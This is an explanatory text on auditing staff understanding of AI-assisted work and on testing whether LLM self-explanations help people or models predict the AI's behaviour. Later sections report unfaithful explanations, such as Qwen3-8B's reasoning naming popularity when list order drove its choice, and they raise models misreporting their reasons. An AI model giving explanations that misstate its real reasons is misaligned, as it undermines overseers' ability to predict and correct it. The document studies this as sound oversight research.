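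Auditors give one of three grades. A pass requires adequate answers on everything they examined. A conditional pass allows gaps in less important areas, or gaps caused by someone leaving, and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap results in a failure. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

After a failure, the company must pause every release, including internal releases, of systems that depend on the contribution until the auditors have verified that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. These consequences fall on the organisation, and Bodkin and colleagues want companies to protect individuals from discipline or poor performance reviews, partly so that people have less reason to bluff.

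A team can appeal its grade to the review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team can't use the appeal as a second chance to study. The restrictions stay in place while the board decides.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small share of a company's work, so they need to know how many audits would reveal a widespread loss of understanding. Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail. The chance that a randomly chosen one passes is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

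1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, at least 17 audits are needed for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.992).

This assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet, which is unlikely. If they catch a share *s* of them, each audit has an *fs* chance of revealing a failure, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fs*)^*n*. For example, if 10 per cent of contributions would fail and auditors catch 60 per cent of those, each audit has a 6 per cent chance of finding a failure. The number of audits needed for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one then rises from 44 to 75. The first three columns of figures match Bodkin and colleagues' figures, and the last allows for auditors who miss some failures.

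| Share that would fail | 50% detection | 90% detection | 99% detection | 99% detection if auditors catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 152 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 75 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 29 |

The 60 per cent is invented, because nobody has measured what share of failures auditors would catch. If auditors always miss one kind of failure, such as failures by teams that talk well, the last column still gives the number of audits needed to find some failure, but no number of audits would reveal that kind.

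Auditors may also fail people who do understand their work. Suppose everyone at a company understands their work, but auditors wrongly fail 5 per cent of contributions. The chance of at least one failure in 44 audits is then 1 − 0.95^44, or about 90 per cent. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of a widespread problem, but it would still stop a release. This makes the appeals process important, and it is a reason to look at the failure rate as well as whether any failure occurred.

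### Cost, cramming and fluent answers

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if 10 per cent of contributions would fail. Two full-time auditors would need about three months and 1,000 hours in total, or about 45 hours per audit. At the same rate, 75 audits would take them 3,400 hours, or about ten months. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours on the pilot, mostly in meetings, not counting the time to set up access and train the auditors. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but it might struggle to find auditors, because they need expert knowledge that few independent organisations have. The organisations that have it may depend on the companies they audit for income or access, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

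Cramming can undermine an audit even though someone who studies the code the night before does end up understanding it. Auditors use the contributions they examine to judge the many they don't. If teams study only after they receive notice, they will understand the audited work better than the rest, and the audit will overestimate their overall understanding. Short notice, unpredictable follow-up questions and a check of records from the time of approval should all help. But auditors are meant to judge what people understood when they approved the work, and people forget. An engineer who understood a change in March may do badly in June, and could look much like one who never understood it.

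People may also secretly get help from AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were not supposed to use AI did so anyway, and in the second about 25 per cent did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm that participants complied. Engineers meeting an auditor in person are easier to watch than these anonymous online workers, but a remote meeting or a bank's online quiz would need similar supervision.

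Fluent speakers may get better grades than they deserve, and nervous people or those working in a second language may get worse ones. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for this, give people time, and repeat answers back to check they have understood them. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tested whether they work in these audits. The pilot would have two auditors grade each meeting separately and aim for 90 per cent agreement. High agreement would show that the criteria are clear, but both auditors could still overrate the same confident speaker. Grading from a written transcript as well would at least remove the effect of voice and manner.

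Nobody has yet reported a trial of comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found few gaps, it could not show whether staff understood their work or the auditors were missing problems. To find out, the pilot's organizers could include some people who had read only an AI's summary of a contribution, without telling the auditors who they were. The share of these people whom the auditors failed would give a first estimate of *s*, which determines whether a company needs 44 audits or 75.

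## Testing whether people can predict the AI after reading its explanation

In a prediction test, the tester asks someone what the AI will do in a new case, runs the AI on that case and compares the prediction with the result. Unlike a comprehension audit, this doesn't require examiners who know the work well enough to grade what people say about it, because the AI's behavior shows whether the prediction was right.

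This test is easy to run on the bank's loan rule. The tester makes up applicants, the credit manager predicts whether the rule will approve them, and running the code shows whether the predictions are right. Testing a language model takes more care, because it is often unclear which other questions an explanation covers. Most later studies of counterfactual simulatability build on a method from Chen and colleagues.

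### From eagles to penguins

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the question "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The test has five steps:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. The tester writes counterfactuals, which here are other questions that the explanation might bear on, such as "Can penguins fly?"
3. A person reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to each counterfactual. If the explanation does not settle the answer, the person makes no prediction.
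4. The model answers each counterfactual in a fresh conversation.
5. The tester compares the predictions with the model's answers.

The fresh conversation matters because a model that can see its earlier explanation may follow it. As a check on their method, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues showed a model its earlier explanation, and its new outputs matched the explanation perfectly (*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, 2025).

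The person has to predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true. Suppose a model's explanation is that all birds can fly. If the model also answers that penguins can fly, the explanation is false but still helps people predict the model. An explanation can also be reasonable but a poor guide to the model's other answers. Chen's team asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. But when they asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no.

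Chen and colleagues score an explanation in two ways. Precision is the share of predictions that turn out to be right:

precision = correct predictions / counterfactuals for which the explanation settles an answer

Generality measures how varied those counterfactuals are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those counterfactuals

Here is an invented set for the eagle explanation:

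| Counterfactual | Prediction from the explanation | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Can parrots fly? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Could a pigeon cross a river? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Can bats fly? | None, since bats are not birds | Yes | Not counted |

Three of the four predictions are right, so precision is 75 per cent.

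To calculate generality, one simple way to measure the similarity of two questions is to ignore common words such as "can" and divide the number of words the questions share by the number of different words they contain between them. The sparrow and parrot questions share "fly" and contain three different words, so their similarity is 1/3. Each of the three pairs among the sparrow, parrot and penguin questions has this similarity. The pigeon question shares no words with the others, so its three pairs have a similarity of zero. The average over all six pairs is 1/6, so generality is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. If the tester replaced the pigeon question with "Can owls fly?", generality would fall to about 0.67.

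A tester could raise the generality score just by varying the wording of the questions, so a measure that compares meanings, which Chen and colleagues also tried, is better. Both precision and generality are necessary. The explanation "Eagles can fly" would be very precise, but an overseer could learn almost nothing from it about the model's answers to other questions. In Chen and colleagues' results, the two scores were practically unrelated, so more general explanations were not reliably more or less precise.

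### Precise and plausible explanations

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. The first was answering yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which take several steps to answer. The second was choosing the more helpful of two replies to an online post, and GPT-4 made the predictions for this task in place of people. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers hired online workers who had answered at least nine of 11 questions correctly in a qualifying exam. Language models wrote ten counterfactuals for each explanation, and three workers judged each counterfactual.

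The workers often disagreed about whether an explanation was enough to predict the model's answer to another question. For example, one model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some people thought they could predict from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model evidently compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation doesn't give lifespans for turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore told workers to predict an answer only if it followed from the explanation, using common sense where necessary. Even with this rule, agreement between workers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

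The table shows precision on the yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Explanation written before the answer | Explanation written after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

On average, about 80 per cent of the predictions were right. That is a poor result, because random guessing would be right half the time and the test included only questions that the explanation seemed to settle. The researchers expected explanations written before the answer to lead to more accurate predictions, since the model could use them to reach the answer, but found no clear difference. Both models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

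The researchers also asked people how plausible the explanations were. For each question, they compared four explanations, from two models and two ways of explaining, and calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision. The average was 0.012 on one standard measure and 0.021 on another, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4, so the ratings were not pure noise. The precision scores were also noisy because each was based on roughly six usable counterfactuals, which makes any real correlation look weaker, but a strong relationship would still have been visible. An overseer who picks the most plausible of several explanations is therefore unlikely to have picked the one that best helps them predict the model's answers.

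### Measuring the gain over no explanation

Chen's workers never made predictions without the explanations, so precision of 80 per cent does not show that the explanations helped. People can often guess what a model will say from the question alone. In the invented bird example, someone who knew only that the model had answered "yes" about eagles would probably use their own knowledge of birds. They would predict "yes" for sparrows, parrots and pigeons and "no" for penguins, and get all four right, compared with three when using the explanation.

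A tester therefore needs a baseline, which is how well people predict when they see everything except the explanation. Simulatability gain is the difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

For the birds, this is 75 − 100, or −25 percentage points. An explanation with respectable precision has made prediction worse.

The same gain can mean different things at different baselines. If people are already right 90 per cent of the time, no explanation can add more than 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

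normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose one explanation raises prediction accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent and another raises it from 90 to 95. The gains are 10 and 5 points, but the normalised gain, which is the share of errors removed, is 25 per cent (0.10/0.40) for the first and 50 per cent (0.05/0.10) for the second.

Normalising makes the score less stable when the baseline is high. A baseline of 90 per cent on 50 predictions leaves only five errors to remove, so one changed prediction moves the normalised gain by 20 points. With a perfect baseline, as in the bird example, the formula divides by zero. Testers should report both accuracies alongside the normalised figure.

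Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built a baseline into a human test before self-explanations from large language models were common. They compared five ways of explaining two small classifiers, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students took part. In the counterfactual version of the test, a student saw an input, the correct answer, the model's answer and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's answer to the altered version. The student later repeated the same items with an explanation of the model's original answer. The model changed its answer on half of the altered inputs, so a student who always predicted no change would have scored 50 per cent.

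Before seeing explanations, students were right about 63 per cent of the time on this version. Only one of the five methods clearly improved on that. It showed students a similar example that the model had learned to compare inputs with, and raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.6. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, grouped by type of data and type of test, and two were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce one on average, so even these two improvements are uncertain. They also asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

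Hase and Bansal's other lasting contribution was to prevent answer leakage, which occurs when an explanation gives away the answer that people are supposed to predict. Three earlier studies had asked people to predict a model's output on the same inputs that the explanations described. Hase and Bansal asked people to predict its output on different inputs.

Leakage is very common. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, with "exhaustion" among the options. A model chose that answer and explained that people who run too hard "are likely to be exhausted". In two collections of explanations written by people, the researchers estimated that 85 and 97 per cent leaked the answer. They do not consider leakage a fault, since a good explanation may well mention its conclusion, but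 it distorts the measurement.

Asking about counterfactuals is usually simpler, but a tester who has to use the same inputs can apply a correction from Hase, Zhang and colleagues. The tester first checks which explanations leak the answer, meaning that it can be guessed from the explanation alone, without the question. The tester then calculates the gain in accuracy separately for explanations that leak and those that do not, and averages the two gains with equal weight. Suppose that, out of 100 explanations, the 90 that leak raise accuracy by 30 points and the other ten lower it by 10. The ordinary gain is 26 points, but the adjusted gain is (30 − 10)/2, or 10.

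### A human test of a language model's explanations

Hong and Roth (2026) combined these ideas in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a before-and-after test of GPT-4's explanations. Their 28 participants were student volunteers with advanced English. Most used language models often, but only two had in-depth knowledge of the research on explaining AI.

The researchers took 50 questions from StrategyQA and wrote or generated seven follow-up questions for each. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up. They rated from 1 to 5 how confidently they could predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, predicted yes or no, and briefly explained their reasoning. Those who had no idea still had to guess but could give the lowest confidence rating. In the second phase, participants saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation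 added.

One of the original questions was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 said no, and explained that the Oscars differ from pins in shape and weight and would probably get damaged. The follow-up question was whether you could do it if someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The explanation makes "yes" more likely, because the modification removes the objection about shape and weight, but the objection about damage still applies.

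The overall results were:

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 | +1.17 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 points |

The normalised gain is

(0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) = 0.020 / 0.386 ≈ 0.05

so the explanations removed about one error in 20. Meanwhile, average confidence rose from just above the point labelled "moderately confident" to well above "confident", although participants still got more than a third of their predictions wrong. The invented credit managers who became 20 points more confident and 2 points more accurate had much the same problem.

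Even the 2 points might be chance. Hong and Roth report 100 questions of each type, which makes 700 in all. If the predictions in the two phases were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 points either way. Fifty questions with seven follow-ups each would give only 350 predictions per phase, and the margin would then be about 7 points.

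This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because participants answered the same questions twice. The test should therefore compare how many predictions went from wrong to right with how many went from right to wrong. A 2-point gain on 700 questions means that 14 more predictions improved than worsened. That gain is statistically significant only if participants changed no more than about 50 of their 700 predictions, or 7 per cent (for example, if 32 improved and 18 worsened). Hong and Roth do not report how many they changed. Because each person gave many answers, the true uncertainty is also larger than either calculation allows for.

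The order of the phases is another problem, because everyone saw the explanations second, on questions they had already considered. A second look alone could have improved their predictions, and tiredness could have worsened them. Hase and Bansal used the same order and attributed any improvement to the explanations, overlooking the possible effect of a second look. A tester could add a group that answers twice without explanations, or give each person explanations for only half of the cases, as the bank did with its 20 managers. A second look seems less likely to account for the whole rise in confidence, which was more than a quarter of the scale.

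The explanations improved prediction accuracy much more for language models than for humans. Human accuracy fell on one of the seven types of question and did not change on another, so "consistently" is too strong for humans in the abstract's claim that "self-explanations consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". The abstract does add that the size of the gain depends on the questions and the judge. The body of the paper describes the human gains more accurately as "modest and uneven", and notes that the small sample limits the study's power to detect small effects.

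Participants' comments help explain why the gains were so small. Explanations helped most when they stated a fact or principle that applied directly to the follow-up. For example, GPT-4 stated that government programmes provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and one participant used this to predict its answer about whether American schools guarantee lunch. Explanations helped less when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not discuss. They could also mislead participants. One saw that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's answer can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

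### How the choice of questions changes the result

Hong and Roth used seven types of follow-up because they suspected the type would affect the result. Three language models wrote one type each, and the other four came from deliberate changes to the original question. The table lists all seven from the easiest to the hardest to predict without an explanation. Its last column shows how often models changed their answer between the original question and the follow-up, which the researchers measured separately.

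| Follow-up | Example | Correct without | Correct with | Model changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a claim stronger or weaker | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% | 40% |
| Adds facts | A question about keeping an animal as a pet now mentions that it is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% | 35% |
| Replaces a key term | A cheetah races a sports car instead of a car | 76% | 80% | 40% |
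| Written by Llama 3.3 | – | 58% | 58% | 52% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% | 53% |
| Reverses an assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% | 53% |

(The seven figures with explanations average 63.6 per cent, not the 63.4 reported overall, so one of them may contain a small error.)

People's accuracy depended far more on the type of question than on the explanation. Without explanations, it ranged from 36 to 82 per cent across question types, and explanations never changed it by more than 6 points. People did well on the types where models usually kept their answer and badly on those where models often changed it, as we would expect if people mostly assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its answer. On reversed assumptions, they did worse than a coin toss with or without the explanation.

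A tester could therefore get very different results from the same explanations, depending on the types of question used. With only the three easiest types, accuracy would rise from 78 to 82 per cent, a normalised gain of 18 per cent. With only the questions written by language models, accuracy would stay at about 53 per cent, a gain of roughly zero. Each type had at most 100 questions, so these differences in gain could be due to chance, but the differences in difficulty are far too large to be.

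Counterfactuals can be too close to the original. If Dana's repayments were €590 a month instead of €600, nobody would need an explanation to predict that the loan rule would treat her the same way. Hong and Roth found that many participants already got near-paraphrases right in the first phase, which left little room for the explanation to improve their predictions. Mayne and colleagues also object to changing only one thing at a time, because a model may combine factors in ways that such a test would miss. A better question for the credit manager would have Dana apply in June, when her recent income is high enough, but with a missed payment in January. To answer correctly, the manager has to realise that the missed payment now decides the case.

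A program that changes more than one thing in an input without regard for meaning can produce nonsense. In Hase and Bansal's test, an automatic edit changed "rich with human events" in a film review to "vibrant with devoid events". After students saw the explanations, only seven of 13 predictions about the edited review were right. The researchers defend such inputs because a model will respond to them somehow, and an overseer who expects garbled or hostile inputs might want to include some. For ordinary use, failing to predict a model's reaction to a sentence nobody would write is weak evidence that its explanation was bad.

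If a counterfactual question is too far from the original question, it tests people's knowledge of the model's beliefs about other things. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's answer is that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on the other side, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The counterfactual question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a person has to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation does not mention. Mayne and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction here would not show that the explanation was misleading.

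Similarity of wording is not a reliable way to judge whether a follow-up question is too close to the original or too far from it. By Hong and Roth's measure, follow-ups that added facts differed from the originals almost as much as those that reversed an assumption, but the AI's answers to them were among the easiest to predict. The tester has to consider what has changed and whether the explanation is relevant to it.

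Mayne and colleagues avoid invented edits by using real records, such as those of heart patients or bank customers. They explain the model's answer about one person and ask for a prediction of its answer about another person, whose record differs in at most two ways. They also include people with different actual outcomes. The bank could pair past applicants this way, but its past borrowers all had year-round salaries, so it would still have to invent cases like Dana's.

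### When people and models know different things

Almost any prediction draws on some knowledge of the world, which the model may not share. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that explains that omnivores can use chopsticks. People would predict that it will say pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. But if the model does not treat pigs as omnivores, it could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, and the wrong prediction would still lower the explanation's score. Chen and colleagues accept this because checking what a model knows for every counterfactual would take too long. In a small test, the tester could ask the model whether pigs are omnivores and drop the question if it answers no.

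A harder problem is that people may ignore the explanation and use their own knowledge. Madsen and colleagues note that this is difficult to prevent, and recommend measuring faithfulness separately. The baseline accounts for what people already know, because they know it with or without the explanation, but not for facts they learn from the explanation. If GPT-4 explains that the school lunch programme exists, a reader who did not know this can now answer questions about school lunches better. That reader will also predict GPT-4 better wherever GPT-4 is right, but may have learned nothing about GPT-4.

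There is some evidence that this happens. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a language model to make the predictions and found that one model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers, though somewhat less than it helped to predict its own. A tester could give a comparison group the same facts from another source, such as an encyclopaedia. If people who read the model's explanation still predicted better, that would be better evidence that the explanation had taught them something about the model. The tester could also include questions that the model gets wrong, since knowing the facts will not help people predict those answers.

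### Open-ended answers and untested cases

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but overseers often have to anticipate longer outputs, such as a summary or a letter to a customer. Nobody could predict the exact wording, so the tester has to decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct. Limpijankit and colleagues address this by splitting an explanation into separate points. For example, if a model explains that its news summaries include the key event and any important quotations, those are two points. A counterfactual is then a new article that contains a key event and quotations. Precision is the share of the points that appear in the model's summary of that article.

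They tried this on news summaries and on medical advice, both by GPT-4 Turbo, with three students checking the results for each task:

| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that a model split into points correctly | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs to which the whole explanation applied | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision, explanation written first | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation written afterwards | 0.89 | 0.59 |

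Medical explanations were harder to test because they depended on details. A model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly and train less hard. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may instead advise them to stop taking it. Someone who had read only the explanation of the first answer would have little basis for predicting this change. The low precision could therefore mean that the explanations were poor, that the model's advice is sensitive to small changes, or that splitting the explanations went wrong. Limpijankit and colleagues consider their method less suitable for this kind of task.

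The high scores for news summaries are also weak evidence that the explanations helped readers predict the model. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have expected that without an explanation, and the study had no baseline to measure how much the explanation added. The students checked whether each point appeared in the article and in the summary, without making any predictions. Their checks show whether the model kept to its explanation, but not what a reader would have understood from it.

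Chen and colleagues suggest a format that would make prediction usable again. The person sees the model's real output mixed with fakes and uses the explanation to pick the real one. With three fakes, someone who guesses will be right a quarter of the time, so the score is easy to interpret. The fakes are hard to write. If an explanation says that the model always includes people's names, the fakes should leave names out but be just as good in every other way. Otherwise people will recognise the real output by its style, and researchers could detect this only by also testing a group that hasn't seen the explanation.

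Whatever the format, a prediction score reflects only the kinds of case in the test. Suppose 2 per cent of the bank's applicants are seasonal workers. The chance that 50 randomly chosen applicants include none of them is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. A manager could predict all 50 decisions correctly and still not know what the rule will do with Dana. Chen and colleagues say that the people who build or use a model should decide which counterfactuals they care about. For an overseer, those probably include rare cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

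## Using another model in place of the human test-taker

Prediction tests take a lot of people's time. Chen and colleagues needed 30 human judgements for a single explanation. Mayne and colleagues instead used five language models, which made about 406,000 pairs of predictions, one without the explanation and one with it. At a minute per prediction, a person would need more than six years of full-time work to make that many.

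If a model predicts better after reading an explanation, the explanation must contain something useful, but a person might not find it, understand it or remember it. Suppose the AI's account of the bank's loan rule is 40 pages long and mentions the three months of deposits only on page 31. A model would process all 40 pages and probably predict that the rule will refuse Dana, but a credit manager might stop at page 5 and miss the deposits.

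### Self-explanations and five predictor models

Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave, and made choices in moral dilemmas. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Except in the dilemmas, the two records in a pair differed in at most two features.

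Each predictor guessed the model's answer to the second question in a pair, without the explanation of the first answer and then with it. Explanations improved the average prediction for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain, the share of errors that explanations removed, ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The table shows some of the results.

| Model explained | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Errors removed | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
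|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 31% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

The finding that between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading comes from the last column. It may overstate the harm, because it includes pairs that the predictors would have got wrong anyway. Some errors were also unavoidable, because a model can't be predicted perfectly if its answers to the same question vary. But this randomness explains only a minority of the errors that remained after explanations were given. The researchers calculated that a predictor given Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer to every question would have avoided 91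 per cent of the errors, while explanations removed 35 per cent.

GPT-5.2's dilemma about the four men and four women is one of the cases in the last column, because all five predictors expected the wrong choice after reading the model's stated principle. Most people would probably have made the same mistake. Across all 18 models, explanations removed only 6 per cent of prediction errors on the moral dilemmas, compared with 43 per cent on questions about diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices made predictions significantly worse. An overseer therefore can't rely on a model's average across tasks, and needs a result for the task the model will do.

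In the breast cancer records, misleading explanations were also 1.8 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. On the income questions, they were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used complicated facts, and were not hiding social bias. However, the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the result might not hold for a model that did.

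### How the choice of predictor changes the gain

The size of the gain depended heavily on which model made the predictions. The table shows each predictor's results across all the models explained. I calculated the third column of figures from the first two.

| Predictor | Correct without | Correct with | Errors removed | Expected a change when there was none, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
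| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% → 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% → 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% → 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% → 11.8% |

The three weaker predictors gained more than the two stronger ones, even when the gain is measured as a share of their errors. One reason, judging from the last column, may be that the predictors often predicted a changed answer when the model had kept its answer, and explanations corrected many of these mistakes. The people in Hong and Roth's test seemed to expect answers to stay the same, since they did best on questions where GPT-4 usually repeated its answer. The tasks differed, but some of the gain Mayne and colleagues measured may come from correcting a mistake that people rarely make.

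The predictors agreed more about which models explained themselves well. Agreement between their rankings of the 18 models was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging any four of the five predictors gave almost the same order. A developer can therefore trust the result more for judging which of two models gives more informative explanations than for measuring how much the explanations help.

### Explanations from another source

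Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help a predictor more than another model's do. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose own explanations removed 35.9 per cent of the predictor's errors, compared with 31.7 per cent for the replacements. It was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0 and 33.2 per cent.

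In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior job, age and education. The two models disagreed about the other employee in the pair, who had been there longer and had more education. All five predictors were right about each model when given its own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

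Mayne and colleagues see this advantage as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is consistent but small. Between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain remained after the replacement, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting. *Would this change your answer?* found no similar advantage in models trained to predict themselves.

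In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions, which report the parts of an input that most influenced the output. A program finds these parts by altering the input and checking how the output changes. The researchers tested three small open models on 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to the second question. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

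| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence plus its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A short justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential part, rewritten fluently by a model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
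| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent rewriting did not make the attributions more useful, and the stiff template worked much better. People might react differently, since fluent explanations can make them more confident without making them more accurate. A test with model predictors would not reveal this effect.

Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from facts about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned an Office of Eastern Medicine, which was also enough to answer the next question, about when that office was founded. One model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and still improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

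A model's step-by-step reasoning does not always help predictors more than the explanation it writes for users. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose raw reasoning was over five times as long as their explanations. The useful facts may have been harder to find in the longer text. If so, an overseer with little time would have even more trouble finding them.

### Testing explanations of unexpected behaviour

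The questions in these studies came from existing datasets. *Would this change your answer?* instead starts from odd things that models do when they respond to ordinary prompts. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. **Sample:** the target model responds 30 times to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen:** an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour.
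3. **Investigate:** the investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and collects new responses to each version. Another model applies the yes-or-no question to every response, which shows how much each edit changed the behaviour.
4. **Verify:** a judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 9. The function actually returns a number from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently misled it.

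The pipeline can also expose false explanations. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the cause. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a company could afford to check many explanations this way.

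The researchers used these experiments to test three tools for reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into features with short labels. A predictor read the conversation and a proposed edit, and could use one of the tools up to five times. It then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour.

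The table shows results for 1,294 edits to Gemma 3 27B's prompts. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
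| Natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

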